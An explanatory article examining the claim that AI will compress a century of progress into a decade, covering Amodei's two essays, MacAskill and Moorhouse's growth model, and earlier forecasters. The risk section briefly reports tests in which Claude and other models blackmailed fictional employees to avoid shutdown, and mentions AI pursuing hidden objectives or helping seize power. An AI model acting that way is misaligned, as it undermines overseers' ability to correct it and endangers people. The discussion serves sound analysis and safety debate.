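# "A century of progress in a decade": how AI's promoters and its critics use the same claim

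## What the claim of a century of progress in a decade says

A compressed-progress claim is a claim that many years' worth of advances, measured at the old pace, will happen in far fewer years. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the usual version is a century of progress in a decade. Leaders of AI companies use it to describe the cures and abundance they expect from their technology. Writers on the risks of AI also use it to explain why society may soon have to make many hard decisions at once.

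Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its best-known wording in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. A few months later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) made a similar claim about technology as a whole, then listed the dangers.

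### The speed-up factor

Each of these claims implies a speed-up factor, which is the number of years the progress would take at the old pace divided by the number of years in which it is supposed to happen. For a century of progress in a decade, the factor is 10.

Amodei's ranges also give a speed-up of 10 times if one pairs the low ends (50 years in 5) or the high ends (100 years in 10). That is evidently the intended reading, since the essay describes discoveries coming at least ten times faster. But the ranges by themselves also allow a factor of 5 (50 years in 10) or 20 (100 years in 5).

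The factor also leaves out how much time there is for experiments. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a factor of 100 to 200, yet very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, a factor of 100. The length of the period matters because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Any amount of work can go on in parallel within each round of experiments, but a year has time for very few rounds, while a decade has time for many.

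A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including three years for a trial that nothing can hurry. If AI cut the other seven years to zero, the drug would still take three years, which is only 3.3 times faster. A single project can go ten times faster only if the steps that stay at the old speed took no more than a tenth of the original time. A whole field can speed up more than its individual projects, because ten times as many drugs could go through trials in parallel, given ten times as many patients and clinics. Medicine as a whole could therefore progress ten times faster while any particular cure still took a long time to arrive.

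### What retellings leave out

Amodei's 5 to 10 years start once "powerful AI" exists, his term for AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. He wrote that this could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Soon afterwards, the lawyer Ralph Losey wrote in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* that AI might compress 100 years of medical progress into a decade. That sentence leaves out both the range and the starting condition, so anyone who reads it will naturally count from that day. The condition also makes Amodei's claim hard to refute, because slow progress does not count against it until powerful AI exists.

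The claim also varies in what is supposed to speed up. It may be AI research, all of science, or medicine, and these differ in how much of the work consists of thinking and computing. AI research happens largely on computers, whereas medicines have to be tested in living bodies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. One of their two examples of such a field is drug development, which is close to the centre of Amodei's claim. Both could still be right if the rest of technology speeds up by much more than ten times. But evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other, and they are easy to conflate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a short newsletter version of the paper, attaches Amodei's phrase about "a country of geniuses"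 to a century of technological progress in general.

Amodei's estimate begins with discovery, in particular with how often biologists invent powerful new methods such as gene editing. Making patients healthier also requires delivery, which means turning discoveries into approved, manufactured and widely used products. For that step he relies on a separate argument, that trials go quickly when a drug works very well. A reader can accept the estimate about methods and still doubt the argument about trials.

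Lastly, the same words can express a forecast, a goal or a thought experiment. A government that announces a tenfold speed-up of research by some date has set a goal, which is not evidence that anyone expects the speed-up to happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a thought experiment, asking readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years, and only then argue that something comparable is likely. Amodei's essay is harder to classify because it calls the 5 to 10 years a prediction but also sets out to describe a world in which everything goes right.

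### From Good to Karnofsky

The idea is much older than the current AI companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that human survival depended on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not estimate how much faster progress would become.

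*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied Good's argument to the pace of history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was addressing a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that progress will be far quicker once minds greater than human ones drive it, and that developments people had thought "a million years" away will probably happen in the next century. The phrase is plainly a figure of speech, but taken literally it implies a speedup by a factor of 10,000. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

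In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", and that the first 100 of those years would take only 25 calendar years. Both figures follow if every decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, which makes 100 after 25 years. Ten decades yield 20,460. If the rate instead rises smoothly within each decade, the first 100 years of progress take about 30 calendar years, and the whole century yields a little under 15,000. In a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil predicted 40 years of progress by 2021, whereas counting each decade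 at its final speed gives 60.

Kurzweil's 25-year period began with his prediction in 2001 and ended in 2026, whereas Amodei's starts only once a new kind of AI exists. It is hard to say whether Kurzweil's prediction came true, because there is no agreed unit for a year of progress at the 2001 rate. The choice of unit makes a large difference. By Kurzweil's own estimate, the entire twentieth century amounted to only about 25 years of progress at that rate. "A century of progress" could therefore mean a hundred years of progress at the 2001 rate or as much change as the twentieth century brought, and by his estimate the first is about four times as large as the second.

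Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct large charitable grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the argument in the form that most later writers on AI risk would recognise. His August 2021 blog post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, described AI systems that could do all the human work needed to advance science and technology, and called them PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Karnofsky argued that a scarcity of minds holds innovation back because the human population grows slowly, whereas software can be copied. If the systems are as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more such systems, then more ideas lead to more systems, which lead to more ideas. This loop does not require any single system to become vastly cleverer than a person, so the argument assumes less than Good's version.

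The claim requires the automation of science to be more or less complete. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called this the weakest point of the whole argument, because AI might manage only 99 per cent of what science needs. The remaining one per cent would be a bottleneck, and how much it slowed progress would depend on how long it took and whether people could find a way round it.

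### Why the same speed-up supports hope and alarm

Kurzweil's essay contains an early example of an optimist and a pessimist relying on the same predicted speed-up, which would bring both the benefits and the dangers of technology sooner. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* magazine that new technologies, including self-replicating machines, might endanger humanity, and had proposed giving up some lines of research. Kurzweil disagreed with the proposal, but he defended Joy when a Nobel laureate on a panel dismissed Joy's fears, saying such machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the rate of progress at the time, but that the coming acceleration would shorten it to 25.

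Part of the explanation is that the same research can be used for good or harm. Knowledge of how a virus infects a cell, for example, helps people make both vaccines and weapons. If AI multiplies the output of biology by ten, some of the additional output will be dangerous, and people who want to misuse it will have it sooner.

The other part of the claim is that legislatures, courts, regulators and voters have no reason to keep pace with faster invention. If every human activity sped up equally, people would have as much time for each decision, relative to everything else, as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the uneven speed-up asymmetric acceleration, and one of their examples comes from the pandemic. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.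 A few weeks matter little when inventions are years apart, but at ten times the pace, as much would happen during a one-month delay as used to happen in ten months.

This second reason for alarm holds even if the AI does exactly what its makers want. Good's condition that the machine be docile points to a further worry, which Karnofsky takes up, that the systems doing the research might have objectives of their own and that nobody might notice until the systems were powerful. Vinge thought human extinction possible. Hope and alarm have gone together in this literature from the beginning, and the hopeful and the alarmed differ mostly in how well they expect institutions and the machines themselves to behave. Someone who thinks a tenfold speedup is fantasy has reason to discount both the promised cures and the sudden pile-up of decisions, although AI could still do harm at an ordinary pace.

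### What promises do before they come true

The sociology of expectations, a branch of social research, has studied since the 1990s what happens when people make such claims, whether or not they are true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it, which means studying how people use talk about the future to gather resources and allies now.

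Van Lente (1993) gave an early account of the mechanism in *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis whose cases include the international race to develop high-definition television. Its central finding is that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004) lay out the steps in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*. Someone makes a vague promise about what a technology could do. People who take it seriously work out what the technology would have to achieve, and this list of requirements justifies a grant and a project, which is sheltered for a while from the demand for a finished product. The results usually fall short of the promise, and a revised promise starts another round. Sometimes confidence collapses instead and the money goes elsewhere, occasionally returning years later for much the same idea.

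*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the journal editorial that scholars now commonly cite for the field. As Barkett (2026) summarises its argument in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. A promise can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, which is one reason it is too simple to treat every bold claim as either an honest forecast or a trick.

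Warnings can also attract attention and money. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, traced the spread of a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. News outlets widely repeated the figure, while a more cautious 2014 study got almost no coverage. Audétat argues that the excitement, most of it gloomy, attracted investors and pushed governments to adopt AI strategies so as not to fall behind. The evidence is mostly about timing (of some 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds appeared in the last two years), and it does not isolate what led the governments to act. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that hopes and fears about human-level AI together narrow political debate because both present its arrival as unavoidable.

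None of this work can show that a compressed-progress claim is false. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by scholars in the field, does report that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results. That is a reason for caution about any new promise, though people who study hype may be drawn to the technologies that disappointed. Barkett closely reads Amodei's essay alongside one by Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, and finds that each makes its author's firm seem indispensable to the future it describes. Barkett acknowledges that this method cannot show whether readers believed it.

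## Dario Amodei's two essays: the same speed-up as promise and as danger

Amodei has written a long essay on each side of the compressed-progress claim. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) covers what could go well, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers what could go wrong. He copied his definition of powerful AI from the first essay into the second, so readers can see fairly precisely which parts of the argument the two share.

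Amodei began his 2024 essay by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits, whereas the risks depended on what people did. He also worried that AI companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists", and thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting one's own investments. He disliked hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He did not entirely follow his own warnings (near the end he writes of "a thing of transcendent beauty"), but they are a useful standard for judging what he said later, when his company had shares to sell.

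### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that can do anything a person working at a computer can do. It has no body, but it can give people instructions and operate laboratory equipment. Millions of copies each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The definition combines abilities that could arrive years apart. A system might prove theorems that no human has proved, one of Amodei's examples, well before it can run a programme of experiments better than the best biologist. People could therefore disagree about when the 5 to 10 years begin.

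Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would happen next. The first is that AI would improve itself and solve every problem within days or even seconds. He replies that someone would still have to build the hardware and wait for the experiments. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias with raising this worry, though he doubts that they fully believe it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. This reply is weaker than his first, because someone who thinks data and social obstacles are the real limits would dispute the examples too.

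To work out what lies between the extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. It can be close to zero: more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, that is, how much more intelligence would help with a particular task, how soon, and what would run short first. He lists five things that could run short:

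- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and other people take their time.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits, governments and the need to avoid hurting people.
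- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

All of these except the physical laws may loosen with time. AI might invent experiments on cells that replace slow experiments on animals, or help to simplify the rules for clinical trials. So Amodei expects severe bottlenecks to limit AI at first, and AI to get around them increasingly over time. The framework organises the question sensibly, but it contains no numbers, so it is as compatible with a doubling of the pace of science as with a tenfold increase.

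Amodei applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he accepts that this will probably happen but predicts a smaller effect than people imagine, because the other factors will still limit what the more capable systems can do. Some people who worry about AI think he underestimates what systems more capable than his country of geniuses could do. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat in which Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. He may well be right about drug development, where even a perfect designer has to wait for patients to recover, but this is less clear for tasks such as breaking into computer systems, which involve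 very little waiting.

### Fitting a century of biology into a decade

The number comes from a separate argument about biology. Amodei stresses that he does not have in mind a tool for analysing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to do and then runs them, either through robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. The argument then goes as follows:

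1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Most of them do not depend on one another, so people (or AI systems) can work on many at once.
4. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.
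5. Powerful AI would supply the talent, so 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

The fourth step matters more than it seems to. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and start coming ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress is then only 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of it, which is within Amodei's ranges but far short of a century. For progress to go even nine times as fast, major discoveries would have to account for about 89 per cent of it. Most of the difference between half a century and a whole one therefore depends on the claim that the rest follows, for which Amodei gives no separate evidence. Adding the two halves together is also generous, because if every new tool needs years of ordinary laboratory work before it leads to a treatment, that work limits how fast treatments arrive.

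### Is talent what biology lacks?

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that scientific progress is limited mainly by a shortage of talented researchers. One is that very few people make the major discoveries, and they often make several. He takes this as a sign of skill, since a random search would spread the successes more widely. This is probably his best reason. But early success also brings money, equipment and the best students, which would produce some repeat winners even if talent mattered less than he thinks. Research would still need laboratories even if AI could provide the skill.

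He also argues that many discoveries came years later than they could have. His main example is CRISPR, which he describes as a part of the bacterial immune system that people had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. The history supports him less than that suggests. In 1987 researchers saw a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA in a bacterium, with no idea that it was connected to immunity. It was 2005 before several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a comparison that required many sequenced genomes. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007. So biologists spent a good part of those 25 years waiting for data and experiments, although a cleverer observer would presumably have shortened some of the gaps between these steps.

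Amodei adds that promising work often goes without support for years, as the research behind mRNA vaccines did. But colleagues and funders were to blame for that delay, so in his own scheme it is a constraint from humans, and more intelligence would not obviously remove it.

His last reason is that successful projects were often "scrappy" (cheap, or begun as afterthoughts), which he takes to show that ingenuity matters more than money. But people remember the cheap projects that worked, and without knowing how many failed, it is hard to tell whether the successful ones were ingenious or lucky. Luck is a serious possibility if experts could not see their promise in advance, and that is in tension with his argument from repeat winners. Not everything on his list of major discoveries was scrappy, either, since genome sequencing became cheap with the help of a great deal of public money.

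A stronger test would be whether major discoveries became more frequent as biology grew. If talent is scarce, they should have, since there are many times more biologists now than in 1950. Amodei does not check this. He could reply that he means exceptional talent, which hiring more people does not reliably provide, but that would make his claim harder to test.

Amodei offers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool. AlphaFold did far better than decades of human attempts to solve the problem with physics, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. It is good evidence of what AI can do once the data exist, but few parts of biology have data that good.

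In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that bears on the CRISPR example. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database, and that the agents, mostly on their own, found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, one agent spotted the repeated DNA by eye. By early October the finding had become publicly controversial, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

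The result supports Amodei's view that AI can notice things as well as analyse them. But nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it has any use, which puts it roughly where CRISPR was in 1987. If finding out takes a year or two rather than twenty, that will be better evidence for a tenfold speed-up than the discovery itself.

### The forecasts for particular diseases

To make his forecasts, Amodei asks what human scientists would achieve in a hundred years without AI, then assumes that AI would bring it about sooner. He forecasts the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and qualifies parts of it, saying for example that some rare cancers might persist and that damage from existing Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse.

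Amodei's forecast for cancer shows how loose the extrapolation is. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and concludes that human science alone would eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, death rates would fall by 87 per cent in a hundred years, so "most" is fair. But he also suggests that reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible, and even a 95 per cent reduction would take nearly 150 years at the same rate. He expects new cases to fall as much as deaths, although the trend he cites covers only deaths.

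The lifespan forecast has a similar weakness, which he acknowledges. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer children died, and doubling it again would mean slowing ageing itself. Biomedical researchers have objected more to his optimism about clinical trials than to this forecast.

### How the same premises lead to danger

In his 2026 essay, Amodei keeps his earlier definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He also says more about why powerful AI could arrive soon. One reason is scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as companies add computing power and training tasks. The other is that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and he thinks it may be only a year or two from building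 its own successors without human help.

This is a noticeable change of emphasis from the 2024 footnote in which Amodei played down recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible, since the footnote is mainly about progress outside AI. But the five limiting factors, which took up much of the 2024 essay on AI's promise, do not return as a framework in the later essay on its dangers.

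Amodei derives five kinds of risk from the country of geniuses.

The AI might act against people on its own initiative. Amodei rejects the argument that this is inevitable. He argues more modestly that training AI is more like growing something than building it, that strange behaviour is common, and that some of it will be both persistent and destructive. As evidence, he cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after learning that it would be shut down. Other companies' models often did the same.

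People might also use obedient AI to cause mass destruction. Few people now have both the skill and the desire to release a plague, but AI could supply the skill to those who want to. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. A government or an AI company might also use AI to seize power, because drones and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Economic upheaval is another risk. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that a few people could become rich enough to control politics.

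Amodei makes the claim only under the last heading, indirect effects, where he writes that if the world deals with the other risks, it will probably get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". The problems that follow could come very quickly. His examples include much longer lives, attempts to raise human intelligence that make people unstable, new religions invented by AI, and a loss of purpose.

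Both essays assume powerful AI, but most of the dangers would follow from it even if science as a whole hardly sped up. An AI system could seize power, or help a terrorist use methods that experts already know, even if cancer research stayed as slow as ever. A reader who thinks that experiments and trials will hold medicine back therefore has good reason to doubt the cures, but not much reason to dismiss the risks. Most of both can be set aside only by someone who doubts that powerful AI is coming at all.

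The promise and the danger are most closely linked in biology, where Amodei's two essays treat delay very differently. In 2024 he was relaxed about drugs taking a year to get through trials, because that still left time to transform medicine within a decade. In 2026 he pointed out that a disease spreads by itself, whereas a defence requires detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, so a response that takes months comes too late to prevent much of the damage. The two positions are compatible, because a cure is still useful if it arrives a year late, while the same delay during an engineered epidemic could cost millions of lives. Faster discovery would therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, unless the delivery of defences sped up too.

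### What Amodei wants companies and governments to do

Amodei asks AI companies to train their systems to have good values, which Anthropic does partly with a written "constitution" that describes the character it wants Claude to have. He also wants companies to study the computations inside their models, monitor how the models behave in use, and publish the problems they find. To prevent biological attacks, he wants them to run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Classifiers make up nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he fears that companies under competitive pressure will drop them unless the law requires them.

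Amodei wants governments to start with transparency laws like those California and New York have passed, and to add stricter rules only if stronger evidence of danger appears. He would also ban sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, restrict the use of AI for domestic surveillance and propaganda, and tax the very rich more heavily. He thinks trying to stop AI development or slow it substantially is futile, because rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on. But he thinks chip controls might give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to proceed more carefully.

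Some of these proposals would suit Anthropic. It already publishes long reports on its models, and a ban on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei also names AI companies as possible threats to democracy and suggests that a new tax might fall on them in particular, so self-interest does not explain all the proposals.

Timing is a more serious problem. Amodei wants most binding rules to wait for better evidence, but he also thinks AI might be building its own successors within a year or two, and legislatures can easily take that long to pass a single law. He reasonably fears that heavy rules adopted too early would achieve little and provoke a backlash, but on his own timetable the evidence could arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

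### Hedging, dates and institutions

Amodei hedges both essays heavily at the start and much less later. In 2024 he warned that "everything I'm saying could very easily be wrong". In 2026 he said that he did not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood", but soon added that, if current trends continue, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at essentially everything. Anyone who quotes one of the forecasts is likely to omit the general disclaimer.

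Amodei has done something similar to his own work. In 2026 he recalled suggesting in the earlier essay that economies might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. But he had described a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grew by 20 per cent a year, and had stressed that it would not happen by default.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year between the two essays. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026". Fifteen months later he wrote that it could be one to two years away, which means 2027 at the earliest. But he had grown more confident, and now saw a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. He also said that many of the effects on society might take a few years longer.

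The essays differ most in the role Amodei gives institutions. In the hopeful essay, regulators mostly slow things down. He says they arguably should have approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine, and that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Governments do more in the later sections, where they help spread the benefits and a coalition of democracies tries to stay ahead in AI. In the alarmed essay, legislation is the only remedy he sees for companies that behave badly, though he still worries about rules that waste time without making anyone safer.

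Wanting quicker approval of medicines is consistent with wanting stricter rules for AI. But both require institutions that can make good decisions quickly, and Amodei says little about how to get them. He hints at the problem in a footnote to the hopeful essay, where he remarks that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

### How the conditions disappeared

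Some retellings dropped the conditions within days of the 2024 essay. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post from 12 October, quotes the prediction along with the statement that it applies after powerful AI is developed. A week later, another blog, Tao of Mac (2024), wrote of compressing "a century of progress into a mere decade" in a sentence that mentions neither biology nor the starting condition.

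Losey's article opens with a similar line, but the version on his own site, e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, later quotes the prediction in full, so only people who stopped after the opening would have missed the condition. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen co-writes, omitted the famous number and excerpted the passage about returns to intelligence.

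By 2026 the claim was reaching people mainly through headlines. In late August, after Amodei published a post about trust in AI companies, The News International ran *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), whose full headline adds "within a decade". The more widely reported version came on 23 September, when he shared the news of Claude's enzyme discovery. According to 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), a Chinese-language account on the portal Sina, he said that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years might be achievable, hard as that sounds, if AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development.

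The American channel Fox Business covered the same remark that day in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026). The headline and summary keep the word "could" but omit the "if". Seven weeks later, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), described the September remark as Amodei's belief that AI had a good chance of curing most major diseases within a decade. The article omits both the condition and his admission that the goal sounded hard to achieve.

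Journalists are only partly responsible, because Amodei had changed the claim himself. In September, according to Sina, his condition was that people use AI throughout medical research, a much weaker condition than the existence of AI that outdoes Nobel laureates.

In November, in a video for potential Anthropic investors, he dropped that condition too. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin, 2026). In the next quoted sentence he did say "if we do this right", but about an "age of miracles" in general. He also no longer distinguished between the diseases, whereas in 2024, for heart disease, he had predicted only improved treatment.

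Reports of the video differed widely. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) presented the forecast as a promise. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) went back to the 2024 essay, explained that the period was to start only with powerful AI, and set out the separate aim for each disease. But its headline greatly understates his claim, since "less intractable" falls well short of a relic of the past.

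In 2024 Amodei wrote that everything on his list could happen in 7 to 12 years if AI advanced quickly, which means between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 ends in the same year. On a charitable reading, he may have seen no need to mention powerful AI as a condition if he thinks it has arrived or is about to. But his audience could not have known that, and he presented the essay's fast scenario to investors as his expectation. The newer version is at least easier to check because it has a deadline of November 2036.

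## Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion: a century of hard decisions in ten years

Amodei reached his speed-up by judging how often biologists make major discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published five months after his first essay, uses an economic model to reach a similar speed-up for technology as a whole. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse wrote it at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They were addressing people who already expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and who think everything depends on alignment, the problem of making such AI pursue the aims people intend. These people believe that humanity will lose control if alignment fails, and that the AI will solve all the other problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity would have many other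 decisions to make, and very little time to make them.

### The last century in ten years

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" presents a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 are packed into ten years. People land on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the real crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

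The missile crisis is a vivid but imperfect example. It lasted 13 days because of the speed of ships and the pace of talks between two governments, and faster invention would not necessarily have shortened either, though it would have brought the next dangerous weapon sooner. In another version, which is closer to their point, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People then have a tenth of the time to understand each invention and agree what to do about it.

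Asymmetric acceleration most undermines trial and error, which is how societies have usually learned to deal with new technology. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If diplomacy took as long while technology moved ten times faster, they would face 230 years' worth of new weapons in that time. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions to remain limited by how fast people think and by institutions' schedules.

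### How fast AI research effort grows

The rest of the case is an argument that something like this will really happen. It begins with AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute. They combine several trends from the years before 2025:

| | Rate in early 2025 | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
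|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4.5× a year | no growth | 2× a year |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 5× a year |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5× a year | 2× a year | 2.5× a year |
| AI research effort | at least 25× a year | 5× a year | 25× a year |
| Human research effort | 4% a year | 4% a year | 4% a year |

AI reaches parity when it contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible within one. Their accelerated decade begins soon after parity rather than in 2025, so their forecast, like Amodei's, has a starting condition.

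The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two others. The cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, from $20 in late 2022 to about four cents within three years. The hardware for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these would allow the number of equally good copies to grow 25-fold every year. Human research effort grows by only 4 per cent a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster. That ratio compares a yearly increase of 2,400 per cent with one of 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since the AI figure doubles every two and a half months and the human one roughly every 18 years.

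The tenfold fall in cost is the shakiest part. To support it, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that doubling the effective computing power used in training (hardware and algorithms together) roughly halves the cost of running a model. But a footnote gives a weaker relation, in which halving the cost takes four times as much effective computing power. In that case, the number of copies would grow about ninefold a year. The price data are separate evidence for the higher figure, though prices also fall when companies compete harder.

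### From research effort to technology

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard formula from growth economics. If S is total research effort, A is the level of technology so far and g is the yearly growth rate of technology, then

g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where α is a constant. Because of the exponent 0.75, twice the effort raises the pace by a factor of only 1.7, as people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent 2.4 reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort brings only about a fifth of the previous growth rate. Both numbers come from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on productivity since 1930, although the 0.75 is more a working assumption than a measurement.

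On the usual path, research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and technology, measured by productivity, by 1.25 per cent. After a century of this the level of technology is about 3.5 times as high, and that is what "a century of progress" means in this calculation. Getting there in a decade takes two increases in effort:

- The pace has to rise tenfold at the start. Since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10, this takes 21.5 times as much research effort.
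- After that, ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly as before. To keep up the pace, effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which over ten years is a further factor of 29.

Multiplied together, these come to about 620. If effort rises steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation directly gives 280 to 300 years, but the difference does not affect the argument. The formula assumes a modest return on effort, with ten million times the effort producing progress at roughly 30 times the speed.

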